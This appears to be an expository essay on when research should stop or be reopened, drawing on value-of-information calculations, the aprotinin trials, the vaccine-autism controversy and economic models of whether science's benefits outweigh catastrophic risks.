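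For research, the most important condition is that nobody else can use the result to do harm. Good considered one person making one decision, but anyone can read a published result. London and Mohseni cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that other people's responses to information can make people worse off. For example, a hundred families who face the same small risk of a fire they cannot prevent might agree to insure one another. If somebody announced whose house would burn before they agreed, the others would not insure that family. The fire would do the same damage, but one family would bear the whole loss.

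The expected harm from misuse of a finding can exceed its benefit. Suppose a medical finding is worth 30 to patients, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone will use it to do harm worth 5,000. The expected harm is 50, so the finding's expected value is −20. A doctor who thinks only of her own patients would still want it, because other people would bear most of the harm. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the standard view that apparent exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden cost of learning. Here, that cost is the harm to other people, which the doctor does not consider. Good's theorem therefore does not show that society always gains from knowing more.

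### How much is an answer worth?

Most questions carry little danger of misuse, but answering them still costs something. The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone learns something before making it. A study is worth running only if this value exceeds the study's cost.

Suppose a treatment gains 100 if it works and loses 100 if it harms, and withholding it is worth 0. A doctor who is 70 per cent confident that it works should use it, since the expected value is 70 − 30 = 40. If she could find out for certain, she would use it only when it works, for an expected value of 70. Perfect information is therefore worth 30 to her. The same calculation gives very different results as her confidence and the possible harm change:

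| Confidence that it works | Loss if it harms | Best choice now | Its expected value | Expected value with perfect information | Worth of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | Treat | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 98% | 100 | Treat | 96 | 98 | 2 |
| 98% | 5,000 | Withhold | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | Treat | 94.9 | 99.9 | 5 |

Suppose someone is 98 per cent confident that a treatment works, and that it would bring a gain of 100 if it does. If the possible loss is 100, a study that costs 5 is not worth running, because even a perfect answer is worth only 2. If the possible loss is 5,000, 98 per cent confidence does not justify using the treatment, and a perfect answer is worth 98. With that larger loss, a perfect study costing 5 stops being worthwhile only when confidence exceeds 99.9 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the smaller loss.

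A study can become more valuable as a doctor grows more confident that a treatment works. When the possible loss from the treatment is 5,000, a perfect answer is worth 70 to a doctor who is 70 per cent confident, and more to one who is 98 per cent confident. Both would withhold the treatment without the study, so it can help only by showing that the treatment works, which is more likely at 98 per cent confidence.

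Real studies are not perfect. *Value of information*, on a trial of treatment for elderly patients, warns that the value of perfect information is only an upper limit, so a study that costs less than this may still not be worth running. Suppose a study gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the treatment works or harms, and the possible loss is 100. The study is worth 20 rather than 30 to the doctor who is 70 per cent confident. It is worth nothing to the doctor who is 98 per cent confident, because a report of harm would lower her confidence only to about 84 per cent, and she would still use the treatment.

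This reasoning holds only if her confidence is justified. If treatments that doctors are 98 per cent sure of turn out to work only 90 per cent of the time, a perfect answer is really worth 10, and she was wrong to reject the study costing 5. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which covers research on how to run clinical trials, uses value of information as one criterion for deciding whether to repeat a study. But it cautions that more research may be worthwhile even when the calculated value is zero, because it could measure the uncertainty more accurately.

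Health economists now do these calculations for real trials. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* reports them for a further trial of allergy testing in people whose medical records say they are allergic to penicillin. The trial would need 1,267 more participants to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference in treatment failure that the researchers were looking for. It would cost £2.37 million and take nearly four years. About 80,000 patients could benefit over ten years. The information would be worth £249 per patient if the trial measured only clinical outcomes, or £3,097 if it also measured costs and quality of life. The total value after subtracting the cost of the trial would be £17.2 million or £241.5 million, respectively.

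The trial is clearly worth running, but not necessarily at that size. The best return, £241.7 million, would come from 840 participants. Recruiting another 427 would cost slightly more than the extra information was worth. The usual calculation of a trial's size would not show this, because it gives the number of participants needed to detect an effect without measuring the value of detecting it.

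### Does knowing the answer close the question?

Some philosophers think a person can stop investigating a question as soon as they know the answer. *Why Suspend Judging?* (Friedman 2017) proposes that people should not inquire into a question whose answer they already know. Christoph Kelp has argued that the goal of inquiring into a question is to know the answer. If so, someone who knows the answer has reached the goal and can stop.

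People who double-check seem to be a counterexample to Friedman's rule. A surgeon may know that she has to operate on the left kidney, but she should still check the chart again before she cuts. Weatherson (2024, *Inquiry*) credits cases like this to the philosopher Jessica Brown and treats them as a serious objection to his own view that what people know is a proper starting point for further inquiry. A defender of Friedman's rule could say that the surgeon is asking a different question, such as whether her memory is reliable. But she answers that question by looking up which kidney it is, so she seems to be inquiring into that too.

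Pettigrew explains double-checking by its expected value. Someone who has just locked a door learns very little by trying the handle again, because if the lock held the first time, it will almost certainly hold the second. But the check takes a second and a burglary could be very costly, so it may still be worth doing. Checking can also restore lost confidence. If a traveller was 99 per cent sure he had packed a bottle of hot sauce, but three days of relying on memory have lowered that to 90 per cent, opening the suitcase restores his confidence.

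Pettigrew holds that people should stop inquiring when doing something else would have a higher expected value, even something as ordinary as making a sandwich. This explains why the surgeon should check the chart once but not forty times. It is harder to explain this with Friedman's rule, because the surgeon presumably knew the answer all along. The rule is also hard to apply to science, where thousands of people work on a question and some may know the answer before others do.

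People may also want an answer for its own sake. Pettigrew notes that unless they are certain, there is always further evidence they could expect to make their beliefs more accurate. A detective who knows that a suspect was at the scene could keep confirming this, or she could look for a motive. Similarly, scientists with no practical decision to make have a good reason to leave a question when other questions would teach them more for the same effort.

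### Aprotinin

Between 1987 and 2002, researchers published 64 controlled trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* (Rosén, 2009) describes an editorial in The Lancet that later argued the effect on bleeding was already clear from the twelfth trial, in 1992. If so, the other 52 trials were not needed to establish it. Patients who received a placebo in those trials went without a drug that would probably have spared some of them a transfusion.

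Many of the researchers seem not to have looked at what others had already found. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* reports that the share of relevant earlier trials cited in each new report fell from a high of 33 per cent to 10 per cent. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of a typical one. None cited the systematic reviews of 1994 and 1997.

Whether the drug raised the risk of death was a separate question. In 2006 and 2008, researchers compared patients' records and found more deaths among those who had received aprotinin. The largest study covered 78,199 patients. But surgeons tended to give aprotinin to patients likely to bleed heavily, who might have been more likely to die anyway. A 2007 review by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 52 studies that the reviewers took to be randomised trials and found no more deaths with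 aprotinin than with placebo.

A trial called BART then compared aprotinin with two other drugs that reduce bleeding. The organisers stopped it early because more patients were dying in the aprotinin group. In the results, published in 2008, the estimated risk of death on aprotinin was 1.53 times the risk on the other drugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.06 to 2.22. About 6 in 100 patients on aprotinin died within thirty days, compared with about 4 in 100 on the other drugs.

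Small trials could easily have missed a difference of that size. In a trial with 50 patients in each group, those rates would produce about three deaths in one group and two in the other. Rosén found that most of the studies in the Cochrane review had fewer than 100 patients. Only 7 of the 51 trials were designed to study deaths, and only 16 specified how long patients were followed. The largest of the 52 studies, with 1,784 patients, was not a proper randomised trial.

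David Henry, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, replied that researchers combine trials partly to study outcomes that no single trial was designed to measure. He pointed out that BART was not designed to detect a difference in deaths either. His team's updated review found more deaths with aprotinin than with the alternative drugs, but still no more than with placebo. Henry accepted that small trials might have failed to report some deaths, which could have hidden a real effect.

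Aprotinin's manufacturer suspended sales in November 2007, but researchers continued to study the drug's safety. *Pharmacological management of perioperative bleeding in cardiac surgery* lists seven safety studies from 2006 to 2013, of which four found more deaths with aprotinin and three found no significant difference. Meybohm, Herrmann and colleagues (2013), in *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk*, combined results from more than 30,000 patients. Compared with the alternative drugs, aprotinin appeared to raise mortality in low-risk and intermediate-risk patients but not in high-risk ones.

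Regulators in Canada and Europe re-examined the evidence and partly reversed the decision to withdraw aprotinin. According to *The Safety and Efficacy of Antifibrinolytic Therapy in Neonatal Cardiac Surgery*, Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency both consider that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks in coronary bypass operations done without other heart surgery. The European reviewers, who reported in 2012, had doubts about how the BART trial was conducted, including differences in how patients received the anti-clotting drug heparin. *Intraoperative Hemostatic Agents in Thoracic Aortic Surgery* reports that researchers still disagree about whether the withdrawal was right.

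By 1992 researchers had good reason to stop asking whether aprotinin reduced bleeding and to start asking whether it was safer than the alternatives, which required a much larger trial. Aprotinin did turn out to have a possible danger, but that doesn't justify the 52 later trials, because most of them were too small to detect it.

### Enough to act, or enough to stop studying?

A doctor who is 70 per cent confident in a treatment should give it to a patient who needs a decision today, but she should also support a study of it if the study is cheap enough. Knowing enough to act is therefore different from knowing enough to stop studying, though people often argue as if one implied the other.

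The tobacco industry argued that it was too soon to act because the research was unfinished. By 1950, British and American researchers had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. In January 1954, US tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. They kept calling the question open for decades, even after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

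In 1954 it was reasonable to want more research on smoking, and some of what followed was valuable. But a smoker who thought there was only an even chance that cigarettes caused cancer already had a good reason to quit. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had run one of the early British studies with Richard Doll, said in 1965 that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this does not entitle anyone to ignore what they already know.

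Glavovic, Smith and White (2021) made the opposite argument about climate change in *The tragedy of climate change science*, calling for a moratorium on climate research because governments already knew enough to act. They repeated the call for general readers the following month in *Scientists call for a moratorium on climate change research* (2022). They argued that society pays for science on the understanding that governments will use it, and that governments had broken this unwritten contract. Governments agreed that the science was settled, yet the signs of damage grew worse every year. The response to Covid-19 had shown that governments could take radical action even on new and incomplete evidence.

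Glavovic and colleagues considered three options for scientists: carrying on as before, doing more social science and advocacy, or starting a moratorium. They thought neither of the first two would bring about the necessary change. They called a moratorium unpalatable, but in a summary on the website of Smith's university, the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, they described it as the option most likely to work.

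Another study confirming that people are warming the climate would probably not change any government's policy, but climate scientists also study other questions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100 that ran from about 0.3 metres with very low emissions to about 1 metre with very high ones. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know where in that range to plan for. If scientists stopped studying the climate, the town would lose that information whether or not it was to blame for its government's inaction.

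It is also unclear why a moratorium would put pressure on governments. A strike works when the employer needs the work, and a government that has been ignoring climate research may be glad to receive less of it. Supporters could reply that a strike by scientists would shock the public into demanding action. That is possible, but it is a prediction about politics, and more knowledge of the climate would not make it more certain.

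### Vaccines and autism

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of twelve children in The Lancet that suggested a possible link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. Researchers had meanwhile looked for the link in much larger groups. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that autism was 0.93 times as common among those who had received the MMR vaccine as among those who had not (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). An increase of more than about 2 per cent would be hard to reconcile with that result. *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026), from the US consumer group CSPI, describes the evidence against a link as decades of strong science.

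In 2025 the US government reopened the question of whether vaccines cause autism. In April the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised to find out by September what was causing a rise in autism. In November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do. *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Kennedy was planning to search millions of Americans' medical records for evidence of a link.

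*Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, PhillyVoice, 2026) describes Kennedy's project as a secretive, multimillion-dollar effort that had missed its deadline and had still produced no evidence linking vaccines to autism. President Trump had nevertheless ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism.

Settling one question may leave a related one open, as happened with aprotinin, and supporters of the new research can point out that MMR is only one of several vaccines children receive. But researchers have studied the related questions too. Manufacturers had removed the mercury-based preservative thimerosal from almost all US childhood vaccines by 2001, and autism diagnoses continued to rise. In 2025 a Danish study of 1.2 million children found no link between autism and the aluminium in vaccines.

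Almost any suggested harm can be described as a link that studies have not ruled out. As Peirce pointed out about physical laws, every measurement has a margin of error, so no study can exclude an effect too small for it to detect. If the possibility of such an effect were enough to keep a question open, investigation of safety questions would never end.

Investigating a settled question can do harm through the way people respond, even if the researchers find nothing. Parents who hear that the government is investigating vaccines may conclude that there is something to find, and decide against vaccinating before any results appear. For *How Robert F. Kennedy Jr.’s Vaccine Agenda Risks a Resurgence*, Callahan (2026) interviewed dozens of people who had worked on US immunisation programmes, and they feared that preventable childhood infections would return. She also reports that changes Kennedy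 was considering could lead manufacturers to leave the US market.

Evidence is useful for a decision only if it can affect that decision, and Trump ordered the changes while the search for evidence was still going on.

### What should reopen a settled question?

The best reason to reopen a settled question is evidence that would be surprising if the accepted answer were right. Mercury's orbit was such evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. But one surprising study may not be enough. Suppose the accepted answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a study would detect a real error 80 per cent of the time but would also find an error 5 per cent of the time when there was none. Among 1,000 such questions, we would expect about 0.8 correct findings of error and 50 false ones, so after a single such finding, the chance that the accepted answer is wrong is only about 1.6 per cent.

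That chance would usually be too low to overturn the answer, but it could easily justify another study if much depends on the answer. A second independent study with the same result would raise the chance to about 20 per cent, and a third to about 80 per cent. The studies have to be independent, because repeating the same mistake three times would prove nothing. The researchers should also say beforehand what they are testing. Someone who searches medical records for links between many vaccines and many conditions, using the usual threshold for statistical significance, can expect about one false alarm in every twenty comparisons.

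Researchers should also look again if they find a serious fault, such as fraud or a mistake in the data, in the evidence that settled the question. The answer may still be right. When Henry's team left out the large study that was not properly randomised, their estimate of the risk of death with aprotinin compared with placebo hardly changed. An answer supported by many separate studies can still hold without one of them, but researchers should reopen the question if the answer rests mainly on the faulty study.

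Public doubt is a weaker reason for another study. After 1998 many parents worried about the MMR vaccine, and a large study could both test the claim and reassure them. That was a good argument for the early studies, but it became weaker with each one, since people who weren't persuaded by ten large studies were unlikely to be persuaded by an eleventh. Anyone who asks for another study should be able to say what result would change their mind, and why the earlier studies could not have produced it.

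A better or cheaper test can be a reason to reopen a question even when nobody has found anything wrong with the old answer. Pettigrew imagines a detective searching through a day of security footage because she thinks DNA testing is too expensive. When she learns that it is cheap, she should switch. Courts had regarded many convictions as settled long before DNA testing existed. Since 1989, lawyers in the United States have used it to clear hundreds of people, some of them after decades in prison.

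## Could science as a whole have become too dangerous to continue?

In September 1927, during a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leeds, the Bishop of Ripon suggested to a congregation that science take a holiday. People outside scientific circles, he said, might be no less happy if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for ten years. The Auckland Sun's *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (1927) quotes him as saying that we could get on very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. According to The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), he thought people could not yet safely use the powers that science kept giving them. Time's *At Leeds* reports that the New York Times doubted he was serious, and that the physicist Sir Oliver Lodge compared him to his own grandmother, who was alarmed by 40-mile-an-hour trains.

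The bishop made a sufficiency claim about most of physical science. His reason was that people would be better off waiting for further discoveries, not that little was left to discover. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, made a similar claim about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy, a leading computer scientist, wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". An article archived by IATP, a US policy institute, reports that he cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) replied that it was arrogant to suppose human logic could foresee the effects of such research.

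The environmentalist Bill McKibben wrote about the same three technologies in *Enough* (2003), but he was more worried about losing what makes a human life meaningful than about mass death. Reason's hostile review, *Enough Already*, quotes his fear that they would "strip freedom from every generation that follows". A more sympathetic reviewer, in Soft Machines' *Not Enough (Yet)*, shares much of his view of what it means to be human but disagrees that we could do without better science and technology.

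None of these critics tried to calculate how dangerous research would have to be to justify stopping it. Some economists have, though their calculations cover deaths and incomes and leave out the loss of meaning that troubled McKibben.

### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asked how long people should keep using an artificial intelligence that made them much richer but might kill everyone. The same reasoning applies to any progress that brings both growth and a risk of extinction.

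Suppose that one more year of progress would permanently raise everyone's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, by a fraction g. It would also carry a probability δ of human extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For each future year of each person's life, going on brings a gain worth g and an expected loss of δ × v. Progress is therefore worth its risk as long as g is greater than δ × v, or

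g / δ > v.

The number of people and the number of future years don't appear in the rule because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones estimated v from the value economists put on preventing a death in the United States. This is about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

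If progress brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, g / δ is 10, which is more than 6, so people should continue. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, g / δ is 5 and they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the rule.

Even at a risk of 1 per cent, people should eventually stop pursuing progress. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. The value of a year of life, v, therefore rises, and progress stops being worth the risk when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls.

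Jones first supposed that *utility*, the economists' measure of wellbeing, grows with the logarithm of consumption. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. If consumption has grown by a factor c, the value of a year of life is

v = 6 + ln c.

It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. At 10 per cent growth a year, this takes 40 years. With an annual risk of 1 per cent, people who follow the rule accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

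He then supposed that utility is bounded, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. In his main example of this kind, the value of a year of life is

v = 7c − 1.

This reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 per cent. People should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If wellbeing levels off faster still, they should stop after 2.4 years.

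The danger and the growth rate are the same in all these cases, so the difference between 40 years and less than five comes entirely from the assumption about how much people gain from being richer. Many economists assume that utility is bounded. Jones found unbounded utility unappealing because, if utility were logarithmic and an AI could deliver infinite consumption, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it.

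The numbers of years are not quite literal, because in this version of the model all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. The 40 years measure how far to push the technology, not when to switch it off. Growth of 10 per cent is also five times the United States' average over the past 150 years. At the historical 2 per cent, the rule would justify an annual extinction risk of up to about a third of 1 per cent, and less if only part of that growth came from research.

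Progress can also save lives, which greatly raises the risk worth accepting. In a second model, Jones considered a one-time risk of extinction from adopting a technology. With bounded utility and growth of 10 per cent, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If the technology also halved the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29 per cent. People who are already rich gain much more from another century of life than from more income. Any calculation for science as a whole therefore has to include medicine.

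### Could faster progress be safer?

Jones's rule treats stopping as safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner questioned this in a 2020 paper, arguing that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to destroy it but too little wealth to spend much on safety. As the newsletter New Things Under the Sun explains, larger economies are more dangerous in his model because they have more advanced technology and more people who might misuse it. But richer people also value safety more. Faster growth would raise the risk at first, but people would become willing to pay for safety sooner.

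Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of development with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts a hundred years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 39 per cent, but if progress is twice as fast, it falls to about 22 per cent. Stopping halfway would be worse than either, because the annual risk would continue indefinitely.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), a later version written with Philip Trammell, makes Aschenbrenner's argument more general. They begin with a model in which the risk in any year depends only on the level of technology. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, however fast technology progresses. If the risk does eventually fall far enough, faster progress reduces the time spent at each dangerous level. Slowing down does not improve the chance of long-term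 survival in either case.

The gain from speeding up development may still be small. In one numerical example, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving, and skipping ten years of development raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument works for dangers that come from *having* a technology, such as the misuse of a published method. It may not hold for dangers that come from *developing* one, such as laboratory accidents. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments faster does not change the total risk, but never doing them avoids it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a complete halt is the safest course when all the danger comes from development. Biology involves both kinds of danger, so their argument is not enough to decide whether biological research should continue.

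They also assume that all technology speeds up together and, in the more detailed version of the model, that governments respond sensibly to danger. Critics of the 2020 paper doubted that wealth would bring safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the worst risks probably come from technology, not from consumption as the model assumed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model, in which technology itself can be dangerous, avoids his criticism. In an online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. In another, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a participant pointed out that if today's risk is low and the coming peak is very high, it might be better to stay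 where we are.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a version dated December 2025, conclude only that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is an argument against stopping everything, but it allows that progress could be too fast.

### Pausing science for a year

These models cover technology or economic growth in general. The economist Matt Clancy studied science specifically in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He compared a future in which science continues with one in which it pauses everywhere for one year.

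In his model, a year without science makes later generations slightly poorer. He estimated that technological progress raises incomes by about 1 per cent a year, and that a pause would reduce this growth by only a quarter for one year, because engineers could keep developing what scientists had already discovered. Incomes would then remain about 0.25 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

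People would also live slightly shorter lives. Global life expectancy had been rising by about a third of a year every year, and Clancy attributed 56 per cent of that to science, partly through its effect on incomes. A year of science therefore adds about 0.19 years, or ten weeks, to the average life.

These gains take a long time to arrive. Clancy assumed that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in the richest countries and another 54 to reach an average person worldwide.

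However, science could also enable small groups, or even individuals, to make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Clancy adopted the phrase "time of perils" for the period after this becomes possible. He assumed that it would begin around 2038 and that a one-year pause in science would delay it by a year.

He introduced the calculation with the example of a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of that period, and U the value of a whole life. Another year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger, for an expected loss of dU. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, which doubles the expected loss to 2dU.

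The benefits of that year of science arrive late enough that, in this simplified version, only the grandchild receives them. Higher income adds about 0.125 per cent to the value of the grandchild's life, and better health adds about 0.261 per cent. Science breaks even when

2dU = (0.00125 + 0.00261)U,

which gives a d of about 0.19 per cent. If the extra danger is greater than that, the parent should want the pause.

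Clancy's full model covers everyone alive now or in future. In the model's simpler form, the break-even risk is about 0.15 per cent a year. Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021, so deaths in the dangerous period would have to reach about one and a half times that rate every year before a pause was worthwhile.

Clancy also built a version with a more realistic model of health, in which medical gains gradually get harder and the number of births stays fixed. Here the break-even risk is 0.13 per cent. With no new danger, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In the simpler version it does 331 times as much, mainly because that version assumes that lower death rates make the population grow faster for ever. Clancy preferred the lower figure. The choice of model changes the estimated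 value of science almost fivefold but hardly changes the break-even risk.

### What the forecasters expected

To estimate the danger, Clancy used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. About half of its 170 participants were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of predicting near-term events, and the others were mostly specialists. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with people of their own type, then debated with the other type and revised their answers. For engineered pandemics, he used the median answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts.

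The participants estimated the chance of an engineered pandemic by certain dates, and Clancy converted their answers into annual death rates. He assumed, for example, that pandemics killing between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity would kill 2 per cent on average. The returns and the values of the future below come from his more realistic health model.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
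| Chance by 2100 of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Extra annual risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Annual risk of extinction in the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Return on science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| How much the long-run future must be worth for a pause to be better, in years of the world's present wellbeing | about 19,000 | about 95 |

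The experts' estimate of the extra risk of death is almost 20 times the superforecasters', but both are well below the break-even level. Even if Clancy had overestimated the benefits of science threefold, the experts' estimate would not justify a pause. Judged by ordinary deaths alone, science has not become too dangerous to continue.

The experts' estimate of the extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters', and this difference affects whether a pause is better. Extinction would also destroy any future humanity might have had, which Clancy valued in years of wellbeing for everyone now alive. A pause is better if that future is worth more than about 95 such years using the experts' estimate, or about 19,000 using the superforecasters'. Many people would expect humanity to have more than a century of good life ahead, but far fewer would confidently expect 19,000 years.

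All this assumes that a pause could delay the danger. Perhaps scientists have already published everything needed to make such viruses, and only better AI is needed to use it. Science would then add no danger, and its return would be positive at any level of risk short of certain death. In the simpler model, with the experts' estimate of ordinary deaths, the return is 227 if the time of perils is about to begin and a pause would delay it, and 305 if it has already begun. Someone who thinks the danger is already here therefore has less reason to stop science than someone who thinks it is approaching.

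Faster science might also help to end the danger. Clancy pointed out that researchers respond quickly to new threats, and that about 5 per cent of academic papers published after May 2020 dealt with Covid-19. The forecasters seemed to expect some improvement. From the experts' answers, Clancy calculated that the annual chance of a major engineered pandemic would be 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13 per cent later in the century.

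### Which forecasters are right?

Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters. The tournament had asked participants to predict one another's answers, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. He took this as a sign that they understood both sides of the argument. But skill at predicting other people's answers about pandemics may not extend to predicting pandemics.

Clancy also suspected that the experts were pessimistic in general. The third of participants who worried most about AI put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 per cent. The least worried third put it at 0.01 per cent. Worrying about AI should not affect anyone's estimate of the risk from asteroids, so one of these groups probably had a general bias. Clancy thought that gloomy people might be more likely to become experts on catastrophe,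 while superforecasters have to correct their biases or lose their standing.

To check the track record of such forecasts, he looked at a survey in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, but apparently only one occurred. This suggests some overestimation, but a single attack is very little evidence, and almost none about the risk of a pandemic that could end civilisation.

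Both groups' forecasts could also be out of date, because the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Clancy expected advances in AI to make biological weapons easier to develop.

Clancy put the chance that the superforecasters were right at 75 per cent. If they were wrong, he gave even odds that it was too late for a pause to help, and even odds that faster science would reduce the danger instead of increasing it. This leaves about a 6 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

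Even a 6 per cent chance that the experts' figures apply and a pause would help could be decisive. If science otherwise has no effect on the risk of extinction, then given the returns in Clancy's more realistic model, the expected loss exceeds the expected benefit once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of the world's present wellbeing. Clancy recognised that a small chance of an enormous loss could dominate the calculation, but he was reluctant to follow a model so far beyond historical experience. He recommended speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate aims.

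### How much should the distant future count?

Forecasting tournaments can't settle how much the long-run future is worth. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's view that humanity will last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If Cowen is right, the experts' estimate of extinction risk is alarming, but the superforecasters' probably isn't. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance that humans will eventually settle the galaxy, but if it were even one in a trillion, the expected value of the future could exceed a million years of present wellbeing. Almost any risk of extinction would then justify a pause.

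People can avoid this by discounting, which means counting each future year a little less than the one before. They would have to discount by about 1.4 per cent a year to value the future at 95 years of present wellbeing, and by about 0.05 per cent to value it at 19,000 years. US government guidance from 2023 went as low as 1.1 per cent for the most distant effects. At that rate, the experts' forecasts would justify a pause, but the superforecasters' would not.

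However, a lower discount rate strengthens the case for a pause only when people include extinction and value what it would destroy. If they leave extinction out, a lower rate strengthens the case for science, because the benefits begin later than the deaths. Clancy used a rate of 2 per cent for the next few generations, to allow for the chance that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. At that rate, benefits that begin in 74 years count for 22 per cent of their full value, and deaths that begin in 15 years count for 74 per cent.

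Jones found an even sharper reversal when a technology also lengthens lives. If it only makes people richer, the risk of extinction they should accept falls towards zero as they discount the future less. If it also halves the death rate, they should accept a one-time risk of more than 90 per cent, because so many future people would live longer. Few readers will find that advice persuasive, and it follows partly from treating a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse. The models show which assumptions matter, but readers who reject those assumptions have no reason to accept the results.

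### Can one number describe all of science?

Clancy's model averages the benefits and dangers of all the science done in a year, although the danger it describes comes from one part of biology. Suppose that 1 per cent of research creates all of the danger and provides 1 per cent of the benefits. Stopping all research would give up a hundred times as much benefit as stopping only the dangerous part, and would make people no safer. An average return of 70 is also no reason to fund an experiment that is far more dangerous than average. Clancy makes an exception for areas with unusually obvious risks, such as gain-of-function research.

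A pause in all science would make sense only if nobody could tell dangerous research from the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that useful and harmful technologies were too closely connected to separate. The bishop's proposal is an example of how easily people can draw the line in the wrong place. The bishop would have closed the physical and chemical laboratories and left physiology alone, but the danger that now worries Clancy comes from the life sciences. Ten years without chemistry would also have delayed Prontosil, the first sulfa drug against bacterial infection, which chemists at the German company Bayer made in 1932.

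Even when people cannot stop a dangerous technology, they may be able to develop a safer one faster. New Things Under the Sun describes a 2012 model of climate change by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Companies in the model improve fossil-fuel technology because most customers buy fossil fuels, so clean energy falls further behind. A carbon tax and subsidies for clean-energy research can reverse this, and once clean energy is cheaper, it may need no more support. Society then becomes safer without permanently giving up growth. If no safe substitute exists, the best society can do in the model is accept slower growth or none.

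### Could anyone stop all of science?

Clancy imagined a worldwide pause to measure what a year of science is worth, but he did not propose one. In practice, he was asking whether a philanthropist should pay to make scientific institutions more effective. A donor can decide not to do that, but nobody can close every laboratory in the world. Martinovich (2003) writes in *'Please, sir, could I have less?'* that McKibben admitted that only authoritarian governments had had even slight success in holding back progress.

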